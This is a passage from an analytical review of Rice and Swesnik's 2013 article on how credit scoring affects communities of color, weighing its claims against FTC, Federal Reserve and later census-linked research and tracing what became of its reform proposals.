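# Rice and Swesnik's "Discriminatory Effects of Credit Scoring on Communities of Color" (2013)

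## The article, credit scores and the divided credit market

*Discriminatory Effects of Credit Scoring on Communities of Color* is an article by Lisa Rice and Deidre Swesnik, published in the Suffolk University Law Review in 2013. It is about credit scores, which use people's credit records to rank them by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on debts. Rice was then a vice president of the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a Washington consortium of more than 220 fair housing groups, civil rights agencies and individuals, and Swesnik was its director of public policy and communications. They wrote the paper for a symposium that Suffolk University Law School and the National Consumer Law Center sponsored in June 2012. Their symposium text (Rice and Swesnik 2012) opens in almost the same words as the printed article.

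The foreclosure crisis prompted the article. Subprime mortgages, higher-cost loans sold as suited to riskier borrowers, had failed in large numbers. Lenders, regulators and legislators were calling for stricter underwriting, the process by which a lender decides whether to lend and on what terms. In practice this partly meant requiring higher credit scores. Rice and Swesnik thought this response misplaced the blame, because prepayment penalties and inflated appraisals had also helped to predict which loans would fail.

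Rice and Swesnik argue that credit scoring harms people of color disproportionately because it draws on a credit market that discrimination had already divided. In this "dual credit market," as they call it, white borrowers had regulated, cheaper credit, while borrowers of color had to rely on costlier and riskier loans. They argue that a score built on this market's records partly reflects the kind of loan a lender offered, as well as how the borrower handled it. They compare it to a driving test in a car with bad brakes. The driver knocks over the cones and fails, but the same driver passes easily in a sound car.

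### How a score is built

Credit scores draw mostly on data from credit bureaus, which collect lenders' reports on borrowers and sell them. A modeler takes a large sample of past customers and tests which entries in their files at a starting date were associated with later trouble repaying. These might include late payments or balances close to the limit. The modeler gives each useful entry a weight, combines the weights into a single number, and can then apply the same weights to new applicants. FICO, the maker of the most widely known US score, keeps its formula secret and publishes only the five broad categories of information it considers, from payment history to types of credit used.

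The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, built a model of this kind for its study of car insurance, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007). Insurance scores predict claims rather than default, but score developers told the FTC that they construct them the same way as credit scores. The FTC's economists started with 180 variables from credit files and picked fifteen for their power to predict what insurers later paid out. They assigned a factor to each value of a variable and multiplied a driver's fifteen factors together to produce the score, scaled so that a higher number meant a lower predicted risk.

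The result is a loose ranking. When the same economists sorted drivers by a commercial score, the lowest-scoring tenth filed more than twice as many collision claims as the highest-scoring tenth. Yet that group filed only 12 claims a year for every hundred cars.

Rice and Swesnik say the weighting is done by experts who assign points subjectively, but the FTC followed a statistical procedure. Their other objection, that tests like these establish a correlation but not its cause, is stronger. They note that insurers have also found correlations between zodiac signs and car accidents. The FTC's economists conceded that they could not tell why credit history predicts insurance claims.

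### Disparate impact, proxies and the car insurance dispute

A lender discriminates intentionally when it treats people differently because of their race, for instance by quoting a Black applicant a higher rate. Disparate impact, which credit law also calls the "effects test", covers rules that are neutral on their face but disproportionately harm a protected group. When Rice and Swesnik wrote, all eleven federal appeals courts that had considered the question accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act of 1968. An executive order now aims to eliminate this kind of liability as far as possible, and the FTC has endorsed the order in a policy statement.

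"Proxy" is a narrower term. It means a variable that predicts an outcome because it stands in for a trait such as race. A score can have a disparate impact without being a proxy. If low scores predict default equally well among Black and white borrowers, and both groups default at the same rate at any given score, then none of the score's predictive power comes from standing in for race. But a lender who relies on the score will still reject Black borrowers more often if their scores are lower on average.

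The article blurs this distinction in its passage on car insurance. Rice and Swesnik write that the FTC found insurance scoring to be "a proxy for race", even with data the industry had selected. Their sentence closely follows *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007), a Consumer Federation of America press release that NFHA and its allies issued. The FTC's own figures are much more modest than "a proxy for race" suggests.

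The economists first predicted each driver's claims from ordinary factors such as age and driving history. When they added credit-based scores, the average predicted cost of claims for Black drivers rose by 10%. Part of that rise could be spurious, because if average claims differ by race, a model without data on race may attribute some of the difference to the score. Statisticians call this error omitted variable bias. So the economists estimated the effect of scores again in a model that also included race, ethnicity and neighborhood income. The rise shrank to 8.9%, and they treated the difference of 1.1 percentage points as the proxy effect.

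| Group | Change in predicted cost when scores are added | Same change, with score effects estimated alongside race, ethnicity and income |
|---|---|---|
| Black drivers | +10% | +8.9% |
| Hispanic drivers | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Non-Hispanic white drivers | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asian drivers | −4.9% | −4.8% |

By this measure, the proxy effect accounts for about a ninth of the increase for Black drivers and a sixth, or 0.7 points, of the increase for Hispanic drivers. Scores also predicted claims within each group, which they could not do if they were only a substitute for race.

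The figures support a finding of unequal effect. The median Black driver stood at the 23rd percentile of scores, and adjusting for age, gender and neighborhood income raised that only to the 27th. Jon Leibowitz, one of the five commissioners, distinguished unequal effect from the claim that scores are a proxy for race more clearly than the article does. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* (2007), he accepted that the analysis countered the theory that scores are principally such a proxy, but still called the gaps a disturbing reminder of the country's history of discrimination.

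NFHA and its allies replied that insurers had "handpicked" the data, and one of them compared the exercise to a study of smoking that used data chosen by tobacco companies. They had support inside the FTC, which announced that it had voted 4 to 1 to release the report, with Pamela Jones Harbour voting against. In her *Dissenting Statement*, Harbour (2007) objected that the FTC had relied on what five companies volunteered when it could have ordered insurers to hand over records under oath. She thought that high-risk drivers were probably underrepresented and that nobody could check independently whether the selection had introduced a bias. She also thought the true proxy effect might be larger.

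In a joint statement answering Harbour, commissioners Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007) pointed out that insurers hold no data on their customers' race and so could not have known which records to manipulate. They added that a separate database of claims had shown the same link between scores and risk. This largely answers the suspicion that insurers rigged the sample by race. It is a weaker answer to Harbour's narrower point, because the three cited the second database only to confirm that scores track claims, and the estimated size of the proxy effect still depends on the five insurers' policies. But the effect would have to be several times larger for "a proxy for race" to be a fair summary.

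The FTC also tried to build a score that would predict just as accurately but with smaller gaps between groups. Its economists fitted one model with race, ethnicity and income held constant, another using only white customers, and a third that gave less weight to the variables on which groups differed most. None of the models met both aims. The economists acknowledged that someone else might succeed, and Harbour suspected that better data would have helped.

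### The federal maps and what came after

Rice and Swesnik argue that credit scores reflect a divided credit market that the federal government helped create. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933 to rescue borrowers from foreclosure, drew "residential security maps" that graded neighborhoods by lending risk. It shaded the lowest grade red, which gave rise to the term "redlining". Rice and Swesnik write that private banks adopted the system and that it later influenced the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured private mortgages. FHA insurance let buyers put 10% down instead of the customary third and repay over as long as 30 years. The agency reserved these terms largely for white neighborhoods. It held that a stable neighborhood needed occupants of "the same racial and social classes", and it recommended restrictive covenants, which were clauses in deeds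 that barred other groups.

Appraisers learned similar rules. A 1951 edition of *McMichael's Appraising Manual* ranked ten groups by their supposed effect on property values, with the English, Germans and Scots at the top, Black people ninth and Mexicans last. According to Rice and Swesnik, such lists stayed in manuals long after the Fair Housing Act.

Later economic historians have challenged the first step in this account. In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) used county records to trace more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, because the FHA had destroyed its records of where its insured loans were located. HOLC had finished about 90% of its refinancing before its mapping project began, and it had lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers. The FHA largely excluded the neighborhoods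 where most Black borrowers lived from the start, before the maps existed, and this pattern hardly changed after HOLC drew the maps.

Prejudice in drawing the lines also explains little of the maps' appearance. In *The HOLC Maps*, Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023) matched almost 300,000 addresses in large cities to census records. More than 95% of Black homeowners lived in red zones, but 92% of the homeowners in those zones were white. The economists looked for Black households clustered just inside a red boundary, where a biased mapmaker might have moved the line to include them, and calculated how much would change if those households were on the other side. Such bias could account for at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in red zones. Most of these households lived deep inside districts that decades of discrimination had already made poor and crowded.

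Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder read the maps differently. In a 2021 study, they used the map boundaries to estimate lasting effects on neighborhoods, with other, similar-looking boundaries as a control. Fishback and colleagues call the analysis rigorous but question its assumptions. If local real estate agents had correctly identified which neighborhoods were already on a different path, the comparison would attribute to the map a decline that would have happened anyway. The analysis also assumes that the maps influenced lending, but there is little evidence that private lenders ever saw them.

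The correction affects Rice and Swesnik's account of the cause more than their conclusion. Federal policy did exclude people from cheap mortgages, through FHA insurance rules that affected access to credit more directly than any map. A more awkward finding for them, from Fishback and colleagues, is that savings and loan associations, which were ordinary mortgage lenders, kept serving both Black and white borrowers whom the FHA considered ineligible. The two halves of the market were therefore never as separate as the phrase "dual credit market" suggests.

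The article next discusses enforcement, slightly simplifying the history. Rice and Swesnik write that federal bank regulators acknowledged their duties under the Fair Housing Act only after civil rights groups sued them in 1976, and that a settlement then required them to collect lending data and examine banks for discrimination. According to Nash's (2008) summary of the case, eleven groups led by the National Urban League sued four agencies, and three of the agencies settled in 1977. The fourth, the Federal Reserve, won dismissal in 1978 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, then voluntarily adopted many of the same measures. The settlements lapsed around 1980.

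### Subprime steering and payday lenders

By the 2000s the complaint had shifted from too little credit to credit on worse terms. Citing federal mortgage data, Rice and Swesnik report that about 54% of Black borrowers and 47% of Latino borrowers received subprime loans in 2005 and 2006, compared with about 17% of white borrowers. These shares don't account for differences in income, savings or credit history, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to discrimination. The article also cites stronger evidence from a study of more than 177,000 subprime loans, which found that borrowers of color were over 30% more likely to get a higher-rate loan after adjustment for creditworthiness. Another estimate it cites is that 55% of subprime borrowers in 2005 could have qualified for a cheaper, standard loan, known as a prime loan.

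The article's most important case is Countrywide Financial, once the nation's largest lender. In December 2011 the US Department of Justice announced that the company, by then part of Bank of America, would pay $335 million to settle allegations of lending discrimination (*Justice Department Reaches $335 Million Settlement to Resolve Allegations of Lending Discrimination*). Countrywide first set a price based on objective facts about the borrower's credit, but loan officers and outside brokers could then change the rate and fees as they saw fit. The government alleged that between 2004 and 2008 more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers paid more than white borrowers for reasons unrelated to risk. Inman (2011) reported an example from the press conference, in which qualified Black borrowers in Los Angeles in 2007 paid on average about $1,200 more in fees on a $200,000 mortgage than similar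 white borrowers.

The second allegation was steering. Staff and brokers could place applicants who qualified for prime loans in subprime ones. From 2004 to 2007, they allegedly did this to thousands of Black and Hispanic borrowers, while white borrowers with similar credit profiles got prime loans. Many subprime loans carried prepayment penalties and interest rates that jumped after two or three years, which left borrowers far more exposed to foreclosure. A Justice Department official told CNNMoney (2011) that most of the victims had no idea it had happened. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

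Steering matters more to Rice and Swesnik's argument than overcharging does, because a foreclosure damages a borrower's credit file and an extra fee at closing does not by itself. Borrowers with similar records were sorted by race into loans with different chances of failing, and a score computed a few years later would not separate the loan's share of the failure from the borrower's. This last step is Rice and Swesnik's inference, because the government's case did not measure later credit scores, but it is a reasonable one. The National Consumer Law Center's *Past Imperfect* (2016) draws the same connection and puts the wealth that foreclosures took from communities of color at nearly $400 billion.

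The case also gives some support to defenders of scoring. The harm came from people departing from a price based on credit factors, and a lender who had stuck to that price would have had less room to overcharge by race. Rice and Swesnik mention the view of scores as "the great equalizer" and answer that many borrowers with high scores got subprime loans anyway. This shows that scores failed to protect people when lenders ignored them, whereas the article's thesis is that scores do damage when lenders follow them.

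The history ends with fringe lenders, which operate outside mainstream banking. Rice and Swesnik cite a California study in which payday lenders were nearly eight times as concentrated in the neighborhoods with the largest shares of Black and Latino residents as in white neighborhoods, and collected almost $247 million a year in fees from the former. They conclude that customers of such lenders will "undoubtedly" have lower scores. The lenders' locations cannot establish that, because people with low scores may go to payday lenders for lack of other options. Credit reporting practices support the conclusion better. Payday lenders generally do not report loans that customers repay on time, but an unpaid loan can enter the file through a collection agency, so borrowing from them can damage a customer's credit record and has little chance of building it.

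## How the article traces bias through the five parts of a FICO score

Rice and Swesnik begin their case against scoring with what gets into a credit file. Lenders report to the credit bureaus voluntarily. Some don't report because it costs money, and others withhold information about their best customers so that competitors won't poach them. Yet these lenders, like payday lenders, can still put a default on someone's file by sending the debt to a collection agency or suing.

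Some small lenders want to report customers who pay on time but can't, because credit bureaus require a minimum number of customer files. Rice and Swesnik describe an informal NFHA survey in which some bureaus required at least 500 files and others 1,000. These minimums often exclude community development financial institutions, which lend in neighborhoods that banks neglect. The article also cites a 2004 consumer group study that found errors in 79% of credit reports, and errors serious enough to cause a denial in 25%. This is weaker support for a racial effect, because the article gives no figures on whose reports contain the errors.

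### Separating the loan's risk from the borrower's

In the article's analogy of a driving test in a faulty car, the same driver takes the course twice and only the car changes, so the car must explain the difference in results. Credit data don't allow that comparison, because nobody can observe how a borrower who fell behind on an adjustable-rate loan with a prepayment penalty would have managed a plain fixed-rate one.

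This matters most for payment history, which makes up 35% of a FICO score and is where Rice and Swesnik have their best data. They rely on a 2010 working paper by Lei Ding and colleagues, who studied mortgages to low- and moderate-income borrowers, comparing low-cost, fixed-rate loans from a special lending program with subprime loans. The researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated from recorded traits how likely each borrower was to end up with a subprime loan, then compared people with similar odds who got different loans. The subprime borrowers defaulted four to five times as often. Prepayment penalties, adjustable rates and higher costs were all associated with more defaults after adjustment for credit scores, and loans made through brokers also did worse.

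Matching is about as close as researchers can get to giving the same borrower two different loans, but it only evens out the traits they can record. If people with less secure jobs were more likely to use brokers, for instance, some of the extra defaults would be due to the borrowers. Ding and colleagues also compared types of loans, not racial groups, so their result has to be combined with figures on who received which loan.

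The article's own numbers allow a rough version of that calculation. A footnote gives mortgage delinquency rates published in May 2010: 6.17% for prime fixed-rate loans and 29.09% for subprime adjustable-rate loans. Suppose that the type of loan causes the whole difference, that every subprime borrower has an adjustable rate, and that everyone else has a prime fixed-rate loan. The subprime shares of 54% for Black borrowers and 17% for white borrowers then give:

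- Black borrowers: 0.54 × 29.09% + 0.46 × 6.17% ≈ 18.5%
- White borrowers: 0.17 × 29.09% + 0.83 × 6.17% ≈ 10.1%

If the loans caused all of the difference in delinquency, borrowers who were identical in every other way would have had delinquency rates more than eight points apart. That figure is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. The subprime shares come from 2005 and 2006, while the delinquency rates come from after the crash, and if the loans caused only half of the difference, the gap would shrink to about four points. In the same footnote, fixed-rate subprime loans have a delinquency rate of 25.69%, so adjustable rates alone explain little of the trouble with subprime loans. The remaining possible explanations are the loans' cost, their other terms and the borrowers themselves.

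### The other four categories

Amounts owed, which makes up 30% of the score, covers how much of their available credit people are using. A $900 balance is moderate against a $3,000 limit but high against a $1,000 limit. Rice and Swesnik reason that people without access to mainstream lenders have less unused credit, so lenders' caution lowers their scores. They cite a San Francisco Federal Reserve study that found about half of Black and Latino people in the area had no bank account. But the study's figure is for bank accounts rather than available credit, and it is unusually high. A national survey cited later in the article found that 21.4% of Black households and 20.1% of Hispanic households had no account.

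More direct evidence on credit limits came from a 2008 study by Cohen-Cole, which found that banks set card limits partly by the racial makeup of a borrower's neighborhood. In *Credit Card Redlining Revisited* (2009), Brevoort reexamined the same database and questioned how that study had calculated its variables.

For length of credit history (15%) and new credit (10%), the article relies mainly on inference. People whom banks turned away, or who borrowed from lenders that don't report, will have shorter recorded histories. They are also more likely to be opening their first accounts, which can lower a score. Being rejected for a loan may lower it further. In 2010 lenders turned down Black mortgage applicants 2.5 times as often as white applicants, so Black applicants may have to try several lenders. FICO allows for people who shop for a single loan within a short period, but someone who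 applies to one lender at a time, waiting for each refusal, may spread the inquiries over months and lose points. Rice and Swesnik acknowledge that nobody had yet shown whether this happens more often to borrowers of color.

The last 10% of the score depends on the types of credit a borrower uses. Rice and Swesnik focus on finance companies, which lend without taking deposits and, according to the article, serve many borrowers whom banks neglect. Their evidence is a Federal Reserve advice page warning that too many finance company accounts "might hurt your score". Rice and Swesnik can't say by how much, because FICO doesn't publish the weights. So for categories that make up 65% of the score, they give a plausible account of how bias could arise but almost no measurements of it.

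### The Federal Reserve's test for proxies

Some of those measurements already existed in a study that the article does not cite. For the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), staff economists matched 301,536 credit records from June 2003 with demographic data from the Social Security Administration, then rechecked the same people's records in December 2004. They built their own scoring model from 19 of 312 available variables and grouped the variables into FICO's five categories. Their scores ran from 0 to 100, so the points below are much larger than FICO points.

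Black people scored 28.3 points lower than white people on average. The model used separate scorecards for thin files, clean files and files with a serious delinquency. The Federal Reserve counted a delinquency as serious if the account was at least 90 days late or had involved a repossession or a charge-off (a debt the lender has written off as a loss). About 17 points of the gap arose because Black people were more often on the two lower-scoring scorecards, mostly the one for serious delinquencies. The other 11.0 points were differences between people on the same scorecard. Payment history accounted for 7.7 of those points and the other four categories for a net 3.3, so Rice and Swesnik were right to put payment history first.

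The economists then checked whether any variable was acting as a proxy for race. If a variable predicts default only because it identifies Black borrowers, it should lose its predictive power in a model fitted to white borrowers alone. They re-estimated all the weights that way, then on the full sample with an adjustment for each racial group's average. Both times, the average Black score rose by 0.1 point. They also looked closely at finance company accounts because critics had raised concerns about them. Adding any one of the finance company variables left out of the model changed the average Black score by at most 0.1 point. The one already in the model kept nearly the same weight in the race-neutral versions, and removing it made the scores less accurate.

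This is good evidence that the model did not use proxies for race, but it can't show whether unfair loans caused the late payments. Suppose brokers steer Black borrowers into loans that often fail. White borrowers who take such loans fall behind too, and in both groups late payments predict more late payments. A model fitted only to white borrowers will weight late payments as heavily as one fitted to everyone, and the steered borrowers will get the same low scores. In the article's analogy, the economists confirmed that every driver lost the same number of points per cone, but they did not inspect the brakes.

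Another Federal Reserve result is harder to reconcile with the article. If bad loans had pushed people's scores below their real reliability, those people should later have repaid more reliably than their scores predicted. The Federal Reserve did find this pattern among recent immigrants, whose short US credit histories lowered their scores. But Black borrowers repaid less reliably than other people with the same scores, even after adjustments for estimated income and location. Rice and Swesnik could reply that these borrowers still had bad loans. The study offers some support for this, since Black borrowers appeared to pay somewhat higher interest on auto and installment loans than white borrowers with similar scores. But the economists had no data on wealth, employment or education, which limits conclusions about the cause. Brevoort, Avery and Canner (2009) summarized the study for an academic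 journal in *Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit*, and Calvin Bradford responded with a commentary on its flaws.

### Evidence from 25 million people

Much better data are now available. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked the credit files of more than 25 million people to census responses and tax returns. They used VantageScore 4.0, a competitor of FICO's that runs from 300 to 850. In 2020 white Americans averaged 719 and Black Americans 621. The gap was already 95 points at age 25 and still 92 at age 60.

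To explain the gap among young adults, the researchers reweighted the Black people in their sample to resemble the white people on one set of features after another. Matching the age and type of people's first accounts closed only 1% of the gap, while matching their late payments and other delinquencies closed another 65%. Black 30-year-olds also had nearly as many accounts as white 30-year-olds, about 10 compared with 11. These results weaken the article's claims about length of history and types of credit, at least for people who entered the credit market after about 2000.

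By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of white people had been at least 90 days late on a payment in the previous four years. Most of these problems did not involve loans. The most common was an unpaid household bill, such as phone, electricity or gas, that had gone to a collection agency. Among 30-year-olds with such bills in collection, Black people owed an average of $984 and white people $787. Medical bills were the next most common problem, followed by credit cards, student loans and car loans. Few of the problems involved mortgages.

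This is a serious problem for the article's central mechanism, in which brokers steer people into riskier loans. Bakker and colleagues point out that phone and utility companies offer largely standard terms, and they think discriminatory loan terms are unlikely to explain most of the repayment gap. The score gap among 40-year-olds also changed little, from 91 points in 2004 to 94 in 2020, so the foreclosure crisis seems to have had little lasting effect on the average, though subprime lending was well under way by 2004. Steering may still have damaged the scores of the people whom Countrywide allegedly steered, but such cases probably account for a small part of the overall difference.

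The same finding supports the article's argument about reporting. Phone and utility bills, like payday loans, usually appear in a credit file only when they go unpaid. So the bills that most damaged young people's records would rarely have helped them if paid. The Federal Reserve's economists had suggested adding rent and other recurring bills to credit files.

Low income explains only a small part of the racial gap in repayment. Each additional percentile of income rank was associated with a delinquency rate about 0.35 percentage points lower. Black people ranked about 16 percentiles below white people in income, which predicts a repayment gap of about 5.5 points, or 15% of the actual 37-point gap. Using fuller income histories and data on wealth, Bakker and colleagues estimated that income and wealth can explain at most 10–35% of the gaps by race, parental income and hometown. Even among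 people with incomes above $300,000 in each of five years, the racial gap was 37 points.

Childhood surroundings seem to matter more. The researchers followed children whose families moved between counties and found that the longer children lived in a place where people repaid their debts, the more likely they were to repay their own as adults. Childhood surroundings accounted for about half of the variation between hometowns, but the researchers call the evidence that this extends to the racial gap suggestive. Moves after about age 25 had no effect. That counts against the idea that the lenders around an adult explain the pattern, an idea close to what Rice and Swesnik say about payday lenders.

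On the other hand, in a survey of 754 young adults, accounting for the use of payday loans, pawn shops and similar services cut the repayment gaps by more than half. This fits Rice and Swesnik's argument, although people already behind on their bills also turn to such lenders. The paper's discussant, Bogan, asked whether the gaps persist because of where people start or because the market amplifies them. Rice and Swesnik argue that the market amplifies them, but the question is still open.

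### Two measures of bias

Whether the scores themselves are biased depends on which people one compares. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years. A score is "calibrated" if the same number means the same risk in every group. This score is miscalibrated in favor of Black borrowers, who look safer than they turn out to be. VantageScore's own 2022 analysis found no such difference, but the company guessed people's race from their ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced the disagreement mainly to the guesswork.

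The result reverses if one starts with people who always paid. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026), an article on the research for the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, reports that Black 25-year-olds with clean records both before and after scoring had scores more than 30 points lower than white 25-year-olds with equally clean ones. This violates "balance", which requires that people who behave the same way get the same scores on average. The gap shrinks by more than half by middle age but doesn't disappear.

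Both findings can be true because each comes from dividing the same people in a different way. For example, a score might have only two values, high and low, and be applied to two groups of 100 people. If 20% of people with high scores and 60% of people with low scores default in each group, the score is perfectly calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 75 (60 repay) | 25 (20 repay) |
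| People with a low score | 25 (10 repay) | 75 (30 repay) |
| Repayers who had a low score | 10 of 70 (14%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

A reliable person in group B is far more likely to have a low score than one in group A, because nothing in her file separates her from the people who will default. Raising the whole group's scores would help her, but it would also raise the scores of future defaulters, so a high score in group B would mean more risk than a high score in group A. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when two groups default at different rates, a score that predicts imperfectly can't both give reliable people in each group the same average score and mean the same risk in each group.

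The real scores fail both tests, and fixing one failure makes the other worse. Bakker and colleagues estimate that including the predictive information in race would widen the gap between Black and white people's scores from about 100 points to about 130. Reliable Black borrowers would then score even further below equally reliable white borrowers.

The calibration result counts against Rice and Swesnik's suggestion that scores overstate the risk of borrowers of color, because on average scores understate it. The result for spotless records supports a part of their argument for which they had little data. Those 25-year-olds had no late payments, so the difference must come from other things in the file, such as balances, credit limits and recent applications. Bakker and colleagues found that groups with lower scores use more of their card limits and have more credit inquiries, as one would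 expect from the article's reasoning. A low score can lead to a low limit, so an ordinary balance takes up more of it and helps keep the score low.

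## The seven reforms, the legal case and what became of them

Rice and Swesnik end with seven proposals. They want credit bureaus to collect more kinds of data and make errors easier to correct, and scoring companies to reveal more about their formulas. They want regulators and developers to test scores for disparate impact, lenders to rely less on scores, and the risk of the loan itself to count. They also want courts and agencies to repair the credit scores of people who suffered discrimination. By late 2026, the most progress had come on new data and loan terms, while federal policy on disparate impact had reversed.

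### More data, fewer errors, open formulas

Rice and Swesnik call for broader data because credit files tend to record failures to pay more readily than payments. They want bureaus to accept reports from credit unions, small community lenders and churches that lend to their members. They also suggest letting people submit proof of their own payments. In 2019 Experian, one of the three national bureaus, introduced a similar service called Boost, which adds on-time phone and utility payments from a customer's bank account to their Experian file. In 2021 the mortgage company Fannie Mae began counting rent payments visible in applicants' bank records, with their permission. Since April 2025 California has required larger landlords to offer tenants rent reporting.

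Newer scoring formulas can use such data. In 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved two of them, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Both include rent payments when a bureau has a record of them, so the change does little for tenants whose landlords don't report them. In July 2025 the agency announced that mortgage lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 in place of the much older FICO version they had long relied on. But Bakker and colleagues found a gap of about 100 points between Black and white Americans in VantageScore 4.0 scores.

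Fuller reporting could also hurt some of the people it is supposed to help. If utilities reported every payment, a customer who often pays a month late but never ends up in collections would get a record of late payments. Voluntary schemes avoid this, but lenders learn less from them, because a customer with no record may have a poor payment history or may not have wanted to sign up.

Rice and Swesnik ask credit bureaus to make errors easier to correct. The 2004 survey they cite found serious errors in a quarter of reports. The FTC published a more careful study in early 2013, in which 1,001 people checked their reports with expert help and disputed what looked wrong. About a quarter found an error that might matter. After the disputes, 13% of participants had a different score, and about 5% had scores that rose enough to put them in a better risk category. That is still a lot of people,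 but far fewer than a quarter of borrowers. In 2017 the bureaus also stopped listing civil court judgments, many of which they could not reliably match to the right person. This removed one way a payday lender's lawsuit could damage a credit file.

The scoring formulas are still secret. Rice and Swesnik argue that this secrecy forces housing counselors to guess when advising clients, and that a step that raises someone's credit score may lower their insurance score. Since 2011, US lenders who reject an applicant because of a credit score have had to disclose the score and the main factors behind it. Applicants learn what counted against them but not how many points a change would add. Scoring companies have a commercial reason to withhold the weights, and also a statistical one, because people who knew the weights could raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

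### Testing scores and relying on them less

Rice and Swesnik want federal agencies to measure the effects of scoring on underserved groups without relying mainly on the industry's data. They also want developers to look for less discriminatory alternatives, which serve a lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Academic researchers have since done much of the measurement. But the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending exams, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley.

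Rice and Swesnik's case for relying less on credit scores rests heavily on Yuliya Demyanyk's 2008 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, *Did Credit Scores Predict the Subprime Crisis?* They present it as two studies, but both footnotes cite the same article. Demyanyk found that the rate of serious delinquency on subprime mortgages doubled from 2005 to 2007 among borrowers with FICO scores of 500 to 600 and almost quadrupled among those with scores above 700. She concluded that the scores had predicted neither the true risk of default on these loans nor the crisis.

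These figures show how fast delinquency grew, but not whether people with low scores were still the riskier borrowers, which is what a score is supposed to predict. The rates in this table are invented, but they grow about as much as Demyanyk's did.

| FICO score | Seriously delinquent, 2005 (invented) | Seriously delinquent, 2007 (invented) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500–600 | 10% | 20% | 2 times |
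| Above 700 | 2% | 7.5% | 3.75 times |

In this example, the score still ranks the groups correctly in 2007, and the gap between their delinquency rates has widened from 8 to 12.5 percentage points. If the low scorers' rate doubles and the high scorers' rate quadruples, the order reverses only if the low scorers' rate was initially less than twice the high scorers' rate. Rice and Swesnik don't give the starting rates, so their evidence can't establish that the ranking failed.

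In the example, though, low scorers go from five times as likely as high scorers to be delinquent to less than three times as likely, and a lender who expected 2% of high scorers to fall behind would have lost heavily. Rice and Swesnik plausibly suggest that this happened because lenders let people with high scores skip the usual checks on income and savings, so a good score could lead to a badly vetted loan. They also report that some high scorers had begun paying their credit cards ahead of their mortgages, which a general score would not predict. All this supports checking incomes as well as scores, but not their suggestion that the score "may be the least significant factor" in assessing risk.

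Rice and Swesnik's best-known example of a lender that did not use FICO scores is Golden West Financial, a California mortgage lender. They report a default rate of 0.75%, against an industry average of 1.04% for similar loans, and attribute the lower rate to careful underwriting and a policy of paying appraisers according to how accurate their valuations were. The figures are undated and come from a letter Rice herself sent to the Federal Reserve in September 2010.

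Golden West's later history undermines the example. The company specialized in adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest due, so that the debt could grow. This is called negative amortization, and it comes first on the article's own list of risky loan features. Wachovia bought Golden West in 2006, as house prices were peaking, and losses on these mortgages helped push Wachovia into its rescue by Wells Fargo in 2008. While prices rise, a borrower in difficulty can sell or refinance, so low defaults in those years are weak evidence of how well a lender chose its customers. Later events don't undermine the article's other example, a North Carolina credit union with a 1.25% default rate among borrowers who would count as subprime, but one credit union can't show how a national market would perform without scores.

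Lenders who put less weight on credit scores must put more on something else, such as income, savings or loan officers' judgment. But income and savings also differ by race, and the Countrywide allegations concerned how loan officers used their discretion.

### Safer loans and repaired scores

Rice and Swesnik had more success with the idea of judging the loan as well as the borrower. They cite a list of risky loan features that NFHA compiled with the National Association of Realtors and the Mortgage Bankers Association. The list includes negative amortization, interest-only payments, balloon payments, terms over 30 years, unverified incomes and fees above 3% of the loan.

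Federal rules that took effect in January 2014 cover most of this list. Mortgage lenders must make a reasonable, documented judgment that the borrower can repay. They get legal protection if the loan is a "qualified mortgage", a category that generally excludes the listed features. Rice and Swesnik describe these features as prohibited, which is slightly too strong, because a lender can still offer an interest-only loan if it gives up the protection. In 2014 regulators also finished a related rule that exempts issuers of mortgage securities from keeping part of the risk if the loans are safe enough to count as "qualified residential mortgages". They defined these the same way as qualified mortgages and set no minimum credit score, so a loan qualifies based on its terms rather than the borrower's score.

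This reform makes the steering of the 2000s harder to repeat, but it doesn't put product risk into the score. A borrower who falls behind on a dangerous loan still loses points as if the loan had been safe. Rice and Swesnik ask for ratings of products and underwriting practices that consumers could consult before borrowing, which wouldn't change how the score treats that borrower either.

Rice and Swesnik want courts and agencies to routinely order repairs to damaged credit scores, and they say Countrywide's borrowers should get them. In the early 2000s, fair housing groups sometimes persuaded a bank to have a predatory loan deleted from the borrower's file as part of a settlement. Later, some lenders would agree only to mark the debt as satisfied, which left the late payments visible.

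No general federal rule requires bad entries to be removed from the credit reports of victims of lending discrimination, though the law provides for removal in other cases. Victims of identity theft can have fraudulent debts blocked, and since 2022 survivors of human trafficking have been able to remove bad entries that resulted from it. In both cases Congress accepted that a debt can be useless for judging the person whose name is on it. Discrimination is a harder case, because a borrower steered into an expensive loan did take it out and might have missed payments on a cheaper one too. Deleting the loan from the report would also erase any payments made on time. Rice and Swesnik admit that secret scoring formulas make it hard to tell which remedy would help a given borrower more.

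### The legal argument in 2013

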